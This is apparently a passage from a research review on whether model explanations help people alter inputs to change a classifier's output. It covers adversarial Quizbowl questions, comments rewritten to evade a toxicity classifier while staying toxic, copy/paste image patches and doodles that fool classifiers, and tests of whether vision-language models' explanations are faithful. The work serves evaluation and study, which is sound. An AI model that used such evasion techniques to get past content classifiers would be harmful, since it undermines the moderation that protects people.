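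The experiment had no group that saw random highlights or a random list. The LIME group partly makes up for the lack of random highlights, because LIME's highlights had the same format as the imitation's and people who saw them did no better than the control group. If highlights of any kind made people try harder or edit more, the LIME group should have benefited too, unless LIME's choice of words was bad enough to cancel the benefit. The experiment had no similar comparison for the list. A list of 40 arbitrary words might prompt people to try more insertions, and with live feedback they would soon discover which ones worked.

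Participants also edited highlighted words whether or not this lowered BERT's confidence. Arora and colleagues counted how often an edit fell on one of the 20% most strongly highlighted words in a review, which would happen about 20% of the time if people edited at random. The first word that participants replaced was one of these 67.2% of the time with LIME, 50.8% with integrated gradients and 47.1% with the imitation's weights. The 20% baseline is too low, since people seldom edit words like "the", but that doesn't explain the difference between methods. LIME would have ranked first if the experiment had measured only whether people followed the highlights, but edits to its highlighted words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words that the other two methods highlighted.

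### Why an imitation could beat direct attributions

LIME and integrated gradients were not better guides than the imitation, even though they analyse BERT itself and the imitation disagreed with BERT on nearly one review in eight. There are several possible reasons for this, and the experiment does not separate them.

A linear model gives each word a single weight. If "Chicago" is evidence that one review is fake, it is evidence in every other review too, so people can apply what they learn from one review to the next. LIME and integrated gradients score a word separately in each text, so the same word may look important in one review and irrelevant in another. This may describe BERT accurately, since its response to a word depends on the words around it. But a person who sees 20 reviews is unlikely to work out how the surrounding words change a word's effect.

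The participants also made edits that the direct methods don't describe. LIME and integrated gradients both compare a word's presence with its absence, so neither estimates the effect of replacing "vacation" with "trip" or of adding a sentence about the bathroom. A table of word weights covers any word someone might add, but only approximately.

LIME's scores may also have been poor. Editing the words it highlighted had relatively little effect on BERT, which suggests a problem with which words LIME highlighted and not just with the readers. If so, the comparison is better evidence about LIME on this classifier than about local explanations in general.

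Finally, the task may suit a linear imitation unusually well. A model that only adds up word weights reproduced 88.2% of BERT's labels, so BERT must have relied largely on patterns that word counts can capture. A linear imitation would probably agree with the model less often on tasks that depend on word order or reasoning, and its weights would be a worse guide to the model's behavior.

Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same reviews, although their participants judged whether a review was really fake and did not edit it. In an experiment with 480 people, highlights from a linear classifier led to more accurate judgements than LIME's highlights for BERT, which in turn led to more accurate ones than highlights based on BERT's attention, a set of internal weights on the words. The linear classifier was itself less accurate than BERT (86.3% against 90.9%). It had learned from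 the true labels and not from BERT, so its highlights can't have helped by describing BERT well. This favours the idea that simple and consistent weights are easier for people to use, whatever model they come from. Many participants said they couldn't see why particular words counted as signs of a fake, so people may be able to use a cue without understanding it.

Researchers could separate the explanations by averaging LIME's or integrated gradients' scores for each word over thousands of reviews and giving people the top 40 words as a list. If that list worked as well as the imitation's, the advantage would come from presenting global cues and not from the imitation.

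### Quiz questions written to defeat a computer

In an earlier project that gave people much more freedom, *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions that people could answer but a computer would get wrong. The questions were for Quizbowl, a competition in which a moderator reads a question aloud and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The clues run from hard to easy, so stronger players can answer sooner.

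The 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions. Of these, 807 targeted a system that searches for matching text and 406 targeted a neural network. As an author typed, the screen showed the system's five best guesses, the point in the question at which it first found the right answer, and the question with its influential words highlighted. A neural network of this kind represents each word as a list of numbers v. The highlight for word i was

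importance(i) = ∂f/∂vᵢ · vᵢ

where f is the network's score for its answer. The product estimates how far the score would fall if every number in vᵢ became zero, which roughly corresponds to deleting the word.

In one example, an author writing a question about Johannes Brahms mentions his "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the system recognises the title at once. When the author gives the title in German instead, the system no longer finds the answer. The change makes the question only a little harder for a well-informed human player.

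A cap on edits would make no sense here because the question writers write from scratch. However, people must still be able to answer the questions, and Wallace and colleagues tested this by running a competition. Human players answered 89.7% of a sample of 60 new questions correctly, compared with 84.2% of 60 standard championship questions, and they answered the new ones earlier. A competition is a stronger check on validity than researchers reading the text and judging for themselves, but it takes more work.

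The new questions were harder for the computers. The accuracy of a third system, which the authors had never seen, fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on the first batch, all written against the search system. The strongest Quizbowl program of the time had beaten a team of human experts by 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions, but it lost to a comparable team by 300 to 30 on the new ones.

It is unclear how much the highlights contributed, because no group of writers worked without them. The writers were experts with unlimited time who could see the system's guesses change as they typed, and that alone might have been enough to make the questions hard. Wallace and colleagues classified a sample of 100 questions by what made them hard, with some questions in more than one category. In 38%, the writer had paraphrased a familiar clue, and the highlights could well have shown which clue to paraphrase.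 But 26% contained clues that were new to the systems, and writing those mainly requires obscure knowledge.

In the records of individual edits, one author removed a phrase containing the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" and added a clue about area, which changed the system's answer from "conic section" to "sphere". Another repeatedly rewrote the highlighted parts of a question but failed to fool the neural network and gave up. In interviews, several authors said that the interface was most useful for revealing stock clues, which question writers use over and over. One of them had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the system recognised it immediately. Seeing the system's guess would also reveal that a question contains a stock clue, but highlights make it easier to tell which clue is responsible.

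*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) describes a later writing competition with a similar interface and newer question-answering models. The competition again used the highlights to help writers produce hard questions.

### When the edit satisfies only the model

Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *RECAST*, studied how people edit comments to satisfy a classifier. Their tool shows how toxic a BERT classifier rates a comment, underlines the words that receive the most attention inside the model, and suggests replacements for some of them. People who used the tool were very good at lowering the classifier's toxicity score. However, human raters did not always agree with the classifier, and they sometimes found these comments more toxic than ones edited without the tool.

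The experiment can't show how much the underlining helped, because people saw it together with the suggested replacements. The tool offers a replacement only after checking that it lowers the classifier's score, so accepting one almost guarantees success. Wright and colleagues justified the underlining partly by showing that it overlapped well with the words they had marked as toxic in 50 comments. That overlap makes the underlining plausible to a reader, but it isn't evidence that the underlined words caused the classifier's output.

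The result also shows why the limits on edits matter. In the hotel experiment, edits could not change a guest's opinion, and the researchers discarded any that did. In a real comment section, nobody checks whether a rewritten insult is still an insult. An explanation that is very useful for changing a classifier's score can make the classifier less effective.

### Current language models

All the models in these experiments are far weaker than the language models people use now. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the hotel-review design on a current model, where one group edits text or prompts using an attribution and a control group edits without one.

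*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this kind of test. Twenty people wrote and revised prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale, aiming to match their own judgement. After at least four rounds of revision, each participant rated 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of the prompt against those ratings. GPT-4o always wrote reasons for its ratings, but only some participants saw them.

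Seven of the 12 people who worked without the reasons improved their prompt's accuracy, compared with two of the eight who saw the reasons. Average accuracy rose from 51.0% to 53.5% without the reasons and fell from 59.0% to 56.3% with them.

This is weak evidence that explanations do harm. If they made no difference, a gap as large as seven of 12 against two of eight would still occur about one time in five. With 50 tweets per person, the average changes amount to little more than one tweet each. Accuracy rose significantly over the rounds in the group without reasons, but He and colleagues tested each group separately, which doesn't establish a difference between the groups. The comparison is also not fully random, because two of the ten people assigned to the explanation group chose to turn the reasons off, one from the start and one after the first round. He and colleagues counted them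 with the ten people assigned to the group without reasons.

The difference in starting accuracy is a further problem. He and colleagues point out that it arose before participants had seen any reasons. But the study measured accuracy against ratings that participants gave at the end, after some of them had spent an hour or more reading GPT-4o's reasons. If this moved their ratings toward the model's, it would raise the score of even their first prompt. There is some sign of such a shift. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.33 among those who saw the reasons and 0.19 among the rest. People who saw the reasons also revised their labelling rules less, perhaps because the reasons persuaded them that the model was already right.

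Unlike LIME's highlights, the reasons are text that GPT-4o wrote to justify a rating, and the experiment did not test whether they describe how it arrived at that rating. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that when people saw GPT-4's own explanations, their confidence in predicting its answers to altered questions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

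Other recent studies have people edit prompts but don't measure whether an explanation made the edits succeed. *PatchLens* (2026) tests a teaching tool that shows people what happens inside a language model as they try out prompts. The tool's users ran 211 distinct prompts, compared with 27 among users of an older tool. The number of prompts measures how much people explored, not whether they got better at predicting or changing the output. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares on-screen controls for adjusting a prompt with ordinary prompting in a study of 12 people, so any benefit could come from the controls rather than from a better understanding of the model.

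The tools for a proper test already exist. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that highlights the influential words, sentences or paragraphs of a long prompt and recomputes the highlights after each revision, and supports it with case studies. *PromptExp* (2024) scores the parts of a prompt in a similar way. Most of the people who evaluated it found it useful for understanding the model, but their opinions are a poor substitute for measuring the edits people make with it.

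An experiment with a current model would also need a different measure of success, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. The hotel classifiers always gave the same output for the same review, so one rerun showed whether an edit had worked. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents instead of people to make the edits, and sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 responses. After an agent renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

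## Experiments in which people alter images or predict the effect of an alteration

Altering a photograph takes more time and skill than rewording a hotel review, so in most experiments on images the experimenter prepares the altered pictures and participants only predict how the model will respond to them. In the few experiments where someone reads an explanation and then designs an alteration, that person is usually one of the researchers, and most of the published pictures show successful alterations.

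### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

One way to explain a component of an image model is to make a picture that activates it. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the component's activation. The resulting synthetic image, called a feature visualization, often contains recognisable shapes, such as an eye or a dog's face. Photographs that activate the component can also help explain it, but they can mislead. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so people can't tell from photographs of dogs which of the two activates the component. Many researchers believed that synthetic images avoid this problem because they isolate what causes the activation.

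Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this belief. They reasoned that people who know what causes a component to activate should be able to predict what happens when a patch hides part of a picture. They used InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each component was a "unit", a grid of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture. They chose 18 units at random, two from each of nine layers.

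For each trial, a program took a photograph that activates the unit very strongly, tried a patch of 90 by 90 pixels in every possible position, and kept the two patched copies that activated the unit least and most. The patch covered about 16% of the picture and had the average colour of the pixels it hid. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and then picked the copy that they thought would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The instructions referred to images that a machine "favoured" and didn't mention activations.

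Five groups of 50 online workers each did 18 scored trials. One group saw no reference images. The others saw synthetic images, natural photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Accuracy was 60% without reference images, 67% with synthetic ones (68% in the paper's abstract), and 66% to 67% with the other three kinds. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points. Synthetic images therefore helped, but no more than strongly activating photographs picked from the dataset.

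Synthetic reference images raised accuracy modestly, from 60% to 67%. If people either know the answer or guess, their accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, where k is the share of trials on which they know it, so k = 2a − 1. By this rough measure, people knew the answer on 20% of trials without reference images and on 34% with synthetic ones. Two rules that use no information about the unit were almost as accurate as people with synthetic images. Picking the copy whose patch hides less of the main object was correct on 63% of trials, and so was picking the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area, such as plain sky.

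Two of the researchers did the task as an expert comparison, completing all ten sets of pictures in every condition. They scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers, so careless participants don't explain the low scores. Zimmermann and colleagues treat the two researchers' scores as an upper limit on what people can do, because the two had designed the task and saw the same pictures several times.

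That limit makes the tie between synthetic images and photographs harder to interpret. The blurred photographs were close to an oracle explanation, because the program had used the same kind of search to find the region that mattered most to the unit and had left only that region sharp. Even they didn't raise accuracy above the other references, so perhaps no reference image could have helped much more on this task. In some trials the two copies activated the unit by similar amounts, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference between them. The experiment is good evidence that synthetic images have no large advantage on this task, but it may have been unable to detect one.

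The comparison with the group that saw no reference images has a smaller flaw. Participants who saw references had to get a block of practice trials entirely right before they could start. The group without references did not, because its practice trials had no obvious right answers. This could have screened out weaker participants from every group except that one and exaggerated the benefit of references. The flaw doesn't affect the comparison between synthetic images and photographs.

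### Why predicting an alteration is a weaker test than choosing one

Zimmermann and colleagues had participants choose between two alterations instead of designing their own, so that they could run the experiment on a large scale. This makes a correct answer less informative, because the program had already done the hardest part of an edit, finding where a patch reduces the unit's response most. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 90-pixel patch can go in 135 × 135 = 18,225 positions, and participants only had to rank two of them. A vague hunch that the unit responds to something on the left may be enough to rank two patches, but not to find the best position.

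A wrong prediction is also less informative than a failed edit. Someone who knows only that a unit responds to yellow and black stripes could cover the stripes, but couldn't use that knowledge to compare the effects of two patches that both leave the stripes uncovered. This fits the hotel-review experiment, where some explanations improved people's edits but none improved their guesses.

Asking people to predict the effect of an alteration gives the experimenter more control than asking them to alter images themselves. All participants judge the same alterations, so differences in drawing skill don't affect the scores, and no one can succeed by covering half the picture.

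When images are simple enough, people can choose the alteration freely. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), participants edited handwritten digits and simple drawings that a program had mislabelled, adding or removing pixels to help the program label them correctly. One group working on the digits had to make the smallest changes it could. Participants saw the program's label and the correct one. If another group had also seen saliency maps, this would have been a guided-edit test on images with a no-explanation control.

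### An oracle explanation that did not clearly help

Im and colleagues tested saliency maps, including oracle maps, on 42 people with some experience of machine learning. Each person did two tasks.

In the model selection task, participants compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels. The other was trained on pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses or trains, so it behaved like a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples with both models' outputs, then answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to be right on a given picture and three about which model a company should deploy.

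The other task used only the correctly trained classifier. Participants saw a picture and a copy with a large blurred rectangle at a random position, and predicted whether the blur would change the classifier's output. They had 32 examples to learn from and answered 12 questions.

Seven groups of about six people took part. One group saw no maps. The others saw maps from Grad-CAM, the oracle, or SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture. Some of these groups had maps only for the examples, and others had them for the questions as well.

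Im and colleagues drew the oracle maps according to simple rules. For model selection, the map for a model that detected a bus or train highlighted a vehicle if there was one, and the map for a model that detected neither highlighted some other object. If the models agreed, the map for the more confident one had a brighter highlight. The difference between the two maps therefore always revealed the answer. For the blurred pictures, the map highlighted a vehicle or a rectangular shape when the classifier detected a bus or train, and showed random speckle when it didn't. These maps conveyed how the classifier behaves in general but did not reveal the answer to every question.

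| Maps that participants saw | Accuracy in choosing the better model | Accuracy in predicting the effect of a blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

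After Im and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. The result closest to significance was that people who had SmoothGrad maps while choosing between models did worse than the group without maps (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083). For the oracle maps that stayed visible during the questions, the p-values were 0.25 and 0.17.

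Even maps that give away the answer produced no detectable benefit, so the lack of a detectable benefit from Grad-CAM is only weak evidence about Grad-CAM. One likely reason is that the experiment was small. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the visible oracle's advantage in predicting blurs was 11 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 27, so the benefit could be large. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the published intervals match those calculated by treating every answer as independent, although each person gave 12 or 15 answers per task.

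The other likely reason is that people couldn't interpret the oracle maps, even though the rules behind them were simple. One participant wrote that a model "looks for long horizontal smears", apparently mistaking the shape of the highlights for something the model detects. An experimenter could explain the rules to participants and check that they can apply them before the test.

Asking each person the same questions with and without maps would also help, because individual differences in skill would then mostly cancel out. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes an experiment of this kind, in which participants first saw a picture with only its classification and later saw it with one of three types of map.

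According to the paper's abstract, explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but the figures support this only for the oracle in model selection. Of the 12 people who saw oracle maps, 5 mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 1 of 6 who saw no maps and 3 of 24 who saw ordinary ones. With so few people, the oracle's advantage could easily be due to chance.

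In the blur task, people with maps gave worse descriptions than people without them. Blurring didn't change the output when the classifier had found no bus or train, and knowing this was enough to answer many of the questions. Five of the 6 people without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with 4 of 12 who saw oracle maps and 3 of 24 who saw ordinary ones. The difference between people without maps and those with ordinary maps is very unlikely to be due to chance. Im and colleagues suggest that people with a map for every picture concentrated on reading each map and missed patterns across pictures. One participant who had Grad-CAM maps decided that the classifier struggled with vehicles seen from certain angles.

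### Pasting objects into pictures

In a copy/paste test, someone reads an explanation, guesses which natural object will mislead the classifier, and pastes that object into a picture. The person has to choose the edit, so success requires a specific idea of what the model gets wrong.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made edits of this kind from descriptions of single neurons. Their method describes a neuron by a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A program searches for the formula that best matches the places where the neuron is active in a set of labelled pictures. The score is the overlap between the two areas:

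IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

M is the set of places where the neuron is strongly active, and C is the set of places where the formula is true. Formulas can correct misleading one-word labels. Limited to one word, the method labelled a neuron "bullring", but a longer formula showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The match is still loose, as the average score rose only from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, where 1 would be perfect.

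The neurons came from the last hidden layer of a network that classifies scenes, so the weight between a neuron and a class indicates how the neuron affects that class. Mu and Andreas looked for neurons that supported a class for a questionable reason. The neuron for water that isn't blue supported "swimming hole". When they turned the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". A neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room".

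Mu and Andreas chose these edits themselves and don't report how many they tried. Nobody attempted the same task without the formulas. The examples therefore show that such edits are possible, but not how often the formulas lead to one. When Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo worked reliably unless it was too small, but a similar edit that turned a street into a "fire escape" was less reliable.

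Mu and Andreas also tried the edits on three other networks. Blue water led to "grotto" in many of the networks, which they take as a sign of bias in the training data. The formula described one neuron in one network, so if the same edit works on networks without that neuron, someone who knew the training data well might have found the edit without the formula. The igloo edit did not work consistently on the other networks, so it is better evidence that the formula revealed something specific to the original network.

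Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for edits that would make a classifier mistake one chosen class for another. They used an image generator to create patches that cause the classifier to label bees as flies in many different pictures. They then looked through the patches for anything resembling a natural object. The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. In one picture, the classifier's output was "bee" with 55% confidence, and after they pasted in a traffic light it was "fly" with 97% confidence.

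The researchers again picked the objects. They limited themselves to ten natural patches for each pair of classes, with one exception, whereas Mu and Andreas report no such limit. Their main figure shows only the six pictures, out of 50, in which the pasted object most increased confidence in the wrong class. The average confidences printed beside the examples cover only those six, so they overstate the effect on a typical picture of a bee.

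For comparison, Casper and colleagues made synthetic images of what the classifier treats as typical of each class. They found little in the fly images that resembled a traffic light. But they already knew that pasting in a traffic light worked, and nobody tried to design an attack from the synthetic images alone. A fairer comparison would give each kind of image to different people who don't know which objects work, and count how many of the objects they paste in succeed. The paper describes the evaluation as a proof of concept.

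### How often pasted objects work

The follow-up *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) shows how much selection can matter. It replaced the person who guesses the object with a program. The program creates synthetic patches as before, then searches about 265,000 natural images for ones that produce similar activity inside the classifier. The study paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the classifier most often confuses with it, kept ten natural patches for each pair, and tested the resulting 50,000 patches on pictures of the original class.

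Of these patches, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%. Among only the best of the ten patches for each pair, the share was about 19%. For all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the classifier on at least one picture. A single striking example is therefore almost no evidence that an explanation is good, since someone who searches hard enough will nearly always find one.

Even the 6.9% figure reflects some selection. The program tested 300 candidates for each pair and kept the ten that most raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. The classes in each pair were also similar. Of 1,000 patches designed to make the classifier label clothing as traffic-related objects, only one worked on at least half the pictures.

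A control experiment used patches cut from pictures of the target class, such as a piece of a fly to make the model classify a bee as a fly. With the same screening, 10.4% of these patches worked at least half the time. This shows that obvious edits can succeed more often than ones inspired by an analysis of the model. It doesn't make the other patches uninteresting, since adding part of a fly can be expected to make a picture look more like a fly.

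*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) does better in this respect. It uses explanations of neurons in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find words that the model wrongly associates with a class, such as "elephant" with "dog". A text-to-image model then generates pictures of cats that include the things these words name. The paper reports how many of 100 generated pictures fooled the classifier and compares this with several baselines, including a random one and one based on similar words. Copy/paste tests by people could report their results in the same way.

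### Redrawing shapes that a computer found

Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, recruited 20 people to copy computer-generated curves onto pictures. For each picture, an optimisation program placed one or three thin black curves to make the classifier get the picture wrong, then shrank them as much as it could. It tested the curves under small random shifts and distortions, because a person's copy would never match the original exactly. If a search failed, the program could start again, up to three times in all.

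Nara and Matsui began with 400 pictures that each classifier had labelled correctly. The participants then copied by hand only the drawings that had worked when the computer made them.

| Classifier | Number of curves | Pictures on which the computer's drawing worked | Pictures on which a person's copy worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 of 400 | 52 of 400 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 of 400 | 208 of 400 |
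| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 of 400 | 35 of 400 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 of 400 | 131 of 400 |

These counts cover all attempts, which is an improvement on hand-picked examples, but the success rate depends on which pictures are included. With three curves, people's copies fooled ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 52% of all the pictures and 84% of the pictures they drew on. For ViT-B/32, which uses the transformer design common in language models, the figures are 33% and 77%. The higher figure in each pair measures how well people can copy a drawing that works, not whether they understand why it works.

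Nobody drew arbitrary curves for comparison, but some would probably have worked by chance, because any wrong label counted as a success. Nara and Matsui's test of whether drawings transfer between classifiers gives a rough idea of how often. Three-curve drawings that people had copied to fool ViT-B/32 also fooled ResNet-50 in 20% of cases, and those copied to fool ResNet-50 also fooled ViT-B/32 in 24%. Arbitrary curves would probably do worse, because these drawings had already fooled one classifier and the two may share some weaknesses. Most of the success with three curves therefore seems to depend on the particular classifier.

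The part of the work closest to a guided edit came afterwards, when Nara and Matsui studied the successful drawings and described the patterns they saw, for example that three small circles on a helicopter make ResNet-50 label it an airplane. They then followed this rule to draw circles on other helicopter pictures, without copying a computer's drawing, and fooled the classifier again. But they present these as selected examples and don't say how often the rules fail. The 20 participants could have tested the rules on new pictures, with half drawing three circles wherever they liked and half drawing three shapes of their own choice.

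### Current vision-language models

The classifiers in these experiments could only choose a label from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question, answers in text, and can also explain its answer. Researchers have begun to test such models by altering pictures, but they do not appear to have given people a current model's explanation, asked them to alter the picture, and compared their results with a control group's.

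People have other roles in the recent work. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) studies what influences these models' decisions. It includes experiments in which 154 people compared original and edited pictures but didn't design the edits. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes objects from pictures, such as a woman's sunglasses, and measures how much the model's answers shift using the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, where p and q are the probabilities of each answer a before and after the edit. The distance runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The sunglasses example scores 0.996, but it is one of several chosen for their large shifts.

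*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a guided-edit test, but uses a language model in place of the person. A vision-language model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. The language model then picks out the things the explanation cites and writes instructions for changing them, and an image editor carries these out. In one example, the vision-language model's explanation cited the strings of a racket it had identified, so the editor replaced them with a solid surface. The vision-language model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

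A model can pass without changing its answer. If it identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, the tyres and windscreen still support that answer after the headlights are removed, but the new explanation must not mention headlights. Each edit scores 1 if both the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited picture, and 0 otherwise. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.60 over 300 pictures and questions, and the others averaged 0.44 to 0.57. Answers fit the edit more often than explanations did. In five runs of the whole benchmark, Gemini's average was 0.58, and it fell to about 0.54 when a different language model chose the edits and judged the results.

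Two people checked a sample of 128 edits. Among the 100 that both people and the automatic judge could score, the two people agreed on 88, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 83 of those 88. This agreement supports the scoring but doesn't show what causes the failures. The model may have named the strings without relying on them, or relied on them and failed to notice that they were gone. Ding and colleagues accept that a failure can come from misreading the picture, and that a pass does not prove an explanation faithful.

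Editing things that the explanation doesn't mention would help separate these possibilities. If a model misses those changes just as often, many of the failures probably come from poor perception. If it detects them much more reliably, that would be stronger evidence against its explanations.

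## How much of the input annotators may change

An experiment needs an area limit, the largest share of the input that an annotator may change or reveal. Annotators who may cover a whole photograph can change almost any classifier's answer, whatever explanation they saw, while those who may cover only a few pixels can hardly change it even with a perfect explanation. Good and bad explanations can produce different results only between these extremes. Text experiments have similar limits, such as the cut-offs on deleted words in the hotel-review experiment, but the studies that show how results depend on area all used images.

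### The effect of a region of a given size

Covering any large region tends to lower a classifier's score, so a fair measure subtracts the fall that a random region of the same size produces. The excess effect at area a is

E(a) = mean D(guided region) − mean D(random region)

where both regions cover a share a of the image, and D is the fall in the classifier's score when a region disappears. If a guided region covering 20% of a picture lowers the classifier's confidence by 30 points and a random one lowers it by 10, the excess effect is 20 points. When a is 0, neither region hides anything, and when a is 1, both hide everything. E is therefore zero at both ends, however good the explanation is.

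The excess effect differs from usefulness because people who see no explanation may also choose better than chance. Usefulness at area a is the excess effect with the explanation minus the excess effect without it. If both groups cover the same area of the same pictures, the random term cancels, leaving only the difference between their average falls. The random regions matter when the groups cover different areas. If people with a saliency map covered 25% of each picture and the control group covered 15%, part of the difference in their results would come from size alone.

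A curve of E over several areas is more informative than its value at one threshold. Suppose one map marks only a dog's face and another outlines the whole dog. The first may do better at 5% of the picture and the second at 30%, so an experimenter who tests a single area could get either ranking. Even when the ranking stays the same, the gap can change. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tests a new kind of saliency map for a vision-language model by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the probability the model then assigns to its original output. On one set of captioned photographs, the new map's lead over the next-best method was 5.5% with 5% of the pixels deleted, 4.8% with 15% and 2.6% with 30%.

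An experimenter could get such a curve from people by asking them to mark the most important 5% of a picture and then extend the region to 15% and 30%. Averaging E over the areas gives a single number for comparing methods, but the average doesn't show whether their curves cross.

### Why random regions are a weak control

A study of photographic composition shows how much the choice of control matters. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three people with professional experience in art, design or photography to mark the parts of a photograph that explain a label such as "diagonal" or "rule of thirds", for 1,327 pairs of photograph and label. The researchers combined the three experts' regions by majority. They then blurred the resulting region or filled it with the photograph's average colour, and measured how far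 a classifier's score for the label fell.

| Region covered | Share of the photograph | Fall in score, blur | Fall in score, average colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' regions | 28% | 1.02 | 2.03 |
| Random, same area | 28% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Regions picked by size alone | 33% | 0.57 | 1.55 |
| Edges | 32% | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| Whole photograph | 100% | 2.31 | 4.08 |

The score is a logit, the number the network computes before converting it to a probability. A fall of 1.02 would lower a probability of 95% to 87%, while a fall of 0.16 would lower it only to 94%. The fill changes the size of the effect, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that it can also change the ranking of attribution methods.

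With blur, the excess effect of the experts' regions over random ones is about 0.85. Dadras and colleagues take this as evidence that the regions matter to the classifier. It is weaker evidence than it looks that the experts found what the classifier relies on, because masks from a simple edge detector lowered the score by 1.10. The detector uses no information about composition or the classifier. Its masks covered slightly more of the photograph, and per percentage point of area the two effects are nearly equal. The paper reports the edge masks only in its supplementary material.

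The random masks are a weak control partly because they appear to have been single pixels scattered over the photograph, whereas the experts marked whole objects and surfaces. Blurring scattered pixels leaves most shapes visible through the gaps. The regions picked by size alone make a fairer comparison. A segmentation program had divided each photograph into candidate regions. This control took the three, anywhere in the photograph, that were closest in size to the median region a separate annotator had marked for the same label on other photographs. Against this control, the experts' advantage shrinks from 0.85 to 0.45 with blur and from 1.66 to 0.48 with the average colour. Another option is to mask each photograph with a region that an expert drew on a different one, which keeps the size and shape realistic but changes the location.

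The experts never saw an explanation of the classifier, so this was not a guided-edit test but, in effect, a no-explanation control. Their result shows how much knowledge of the subject alone can lower the score. To show that saliency maps are useful here, an experimenter would need people with maps to lower the score by clearly more than 1.02, and beating 0.16 would prove almost nothing. Even 1.02 may be too low a target, because the experts were marking what makes a label apply and nobody asked them to lower a score.

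Unequal areas can mislead too. Dadras and colleagues compared two other sets of regions. One set, selected to match the experts' regions as closely as possible, covered 17% of the photograph and lowered the blurred score by 0.55. The other, selected with a template of where each label's regions usually lie, covered 39% and lowered the score by 0.71, although it matched the experts less well. The researchers cite this as a sign that affecting the classifier is different from agreeing with people. They may be right, but the template's regions covered more than twice the area, and the regions that matched the experts had the larger effect per percentage point of area.

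Random regions are still worth including because some explanations fail to beat them, which counts heavily against those explanations. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a program removed pixels in the order a map ranked them and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's score, so a lower number means the score fell faster. Grad-CAM maps for two convolutional networks scored 0.486 and 0.544, against 0.498 and 0.508 for random orders. For a transformer, a map that combines attention weights across the layers scored 0.221, against 0.480 for a random order. Beating a random order is still only weak evidence in a map's favour.

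### Controls that depend on the task and the area

The hardest control to beat varies from task to task. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for a detector that judges whether a photograph in a product review came from an image generator. They accept a heatmap only if the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the best of three trivial controls is entirely above zero. The controls, none of which uses the detector, are a random map, a blob in the centre of the picture and a map of the picture's edges. To test a map, a program blurred the highest-ranked 15% of the picture, then 30%, 45%, 60%, 80% and all of it, and the researchers averaged the falls in the detector's score.

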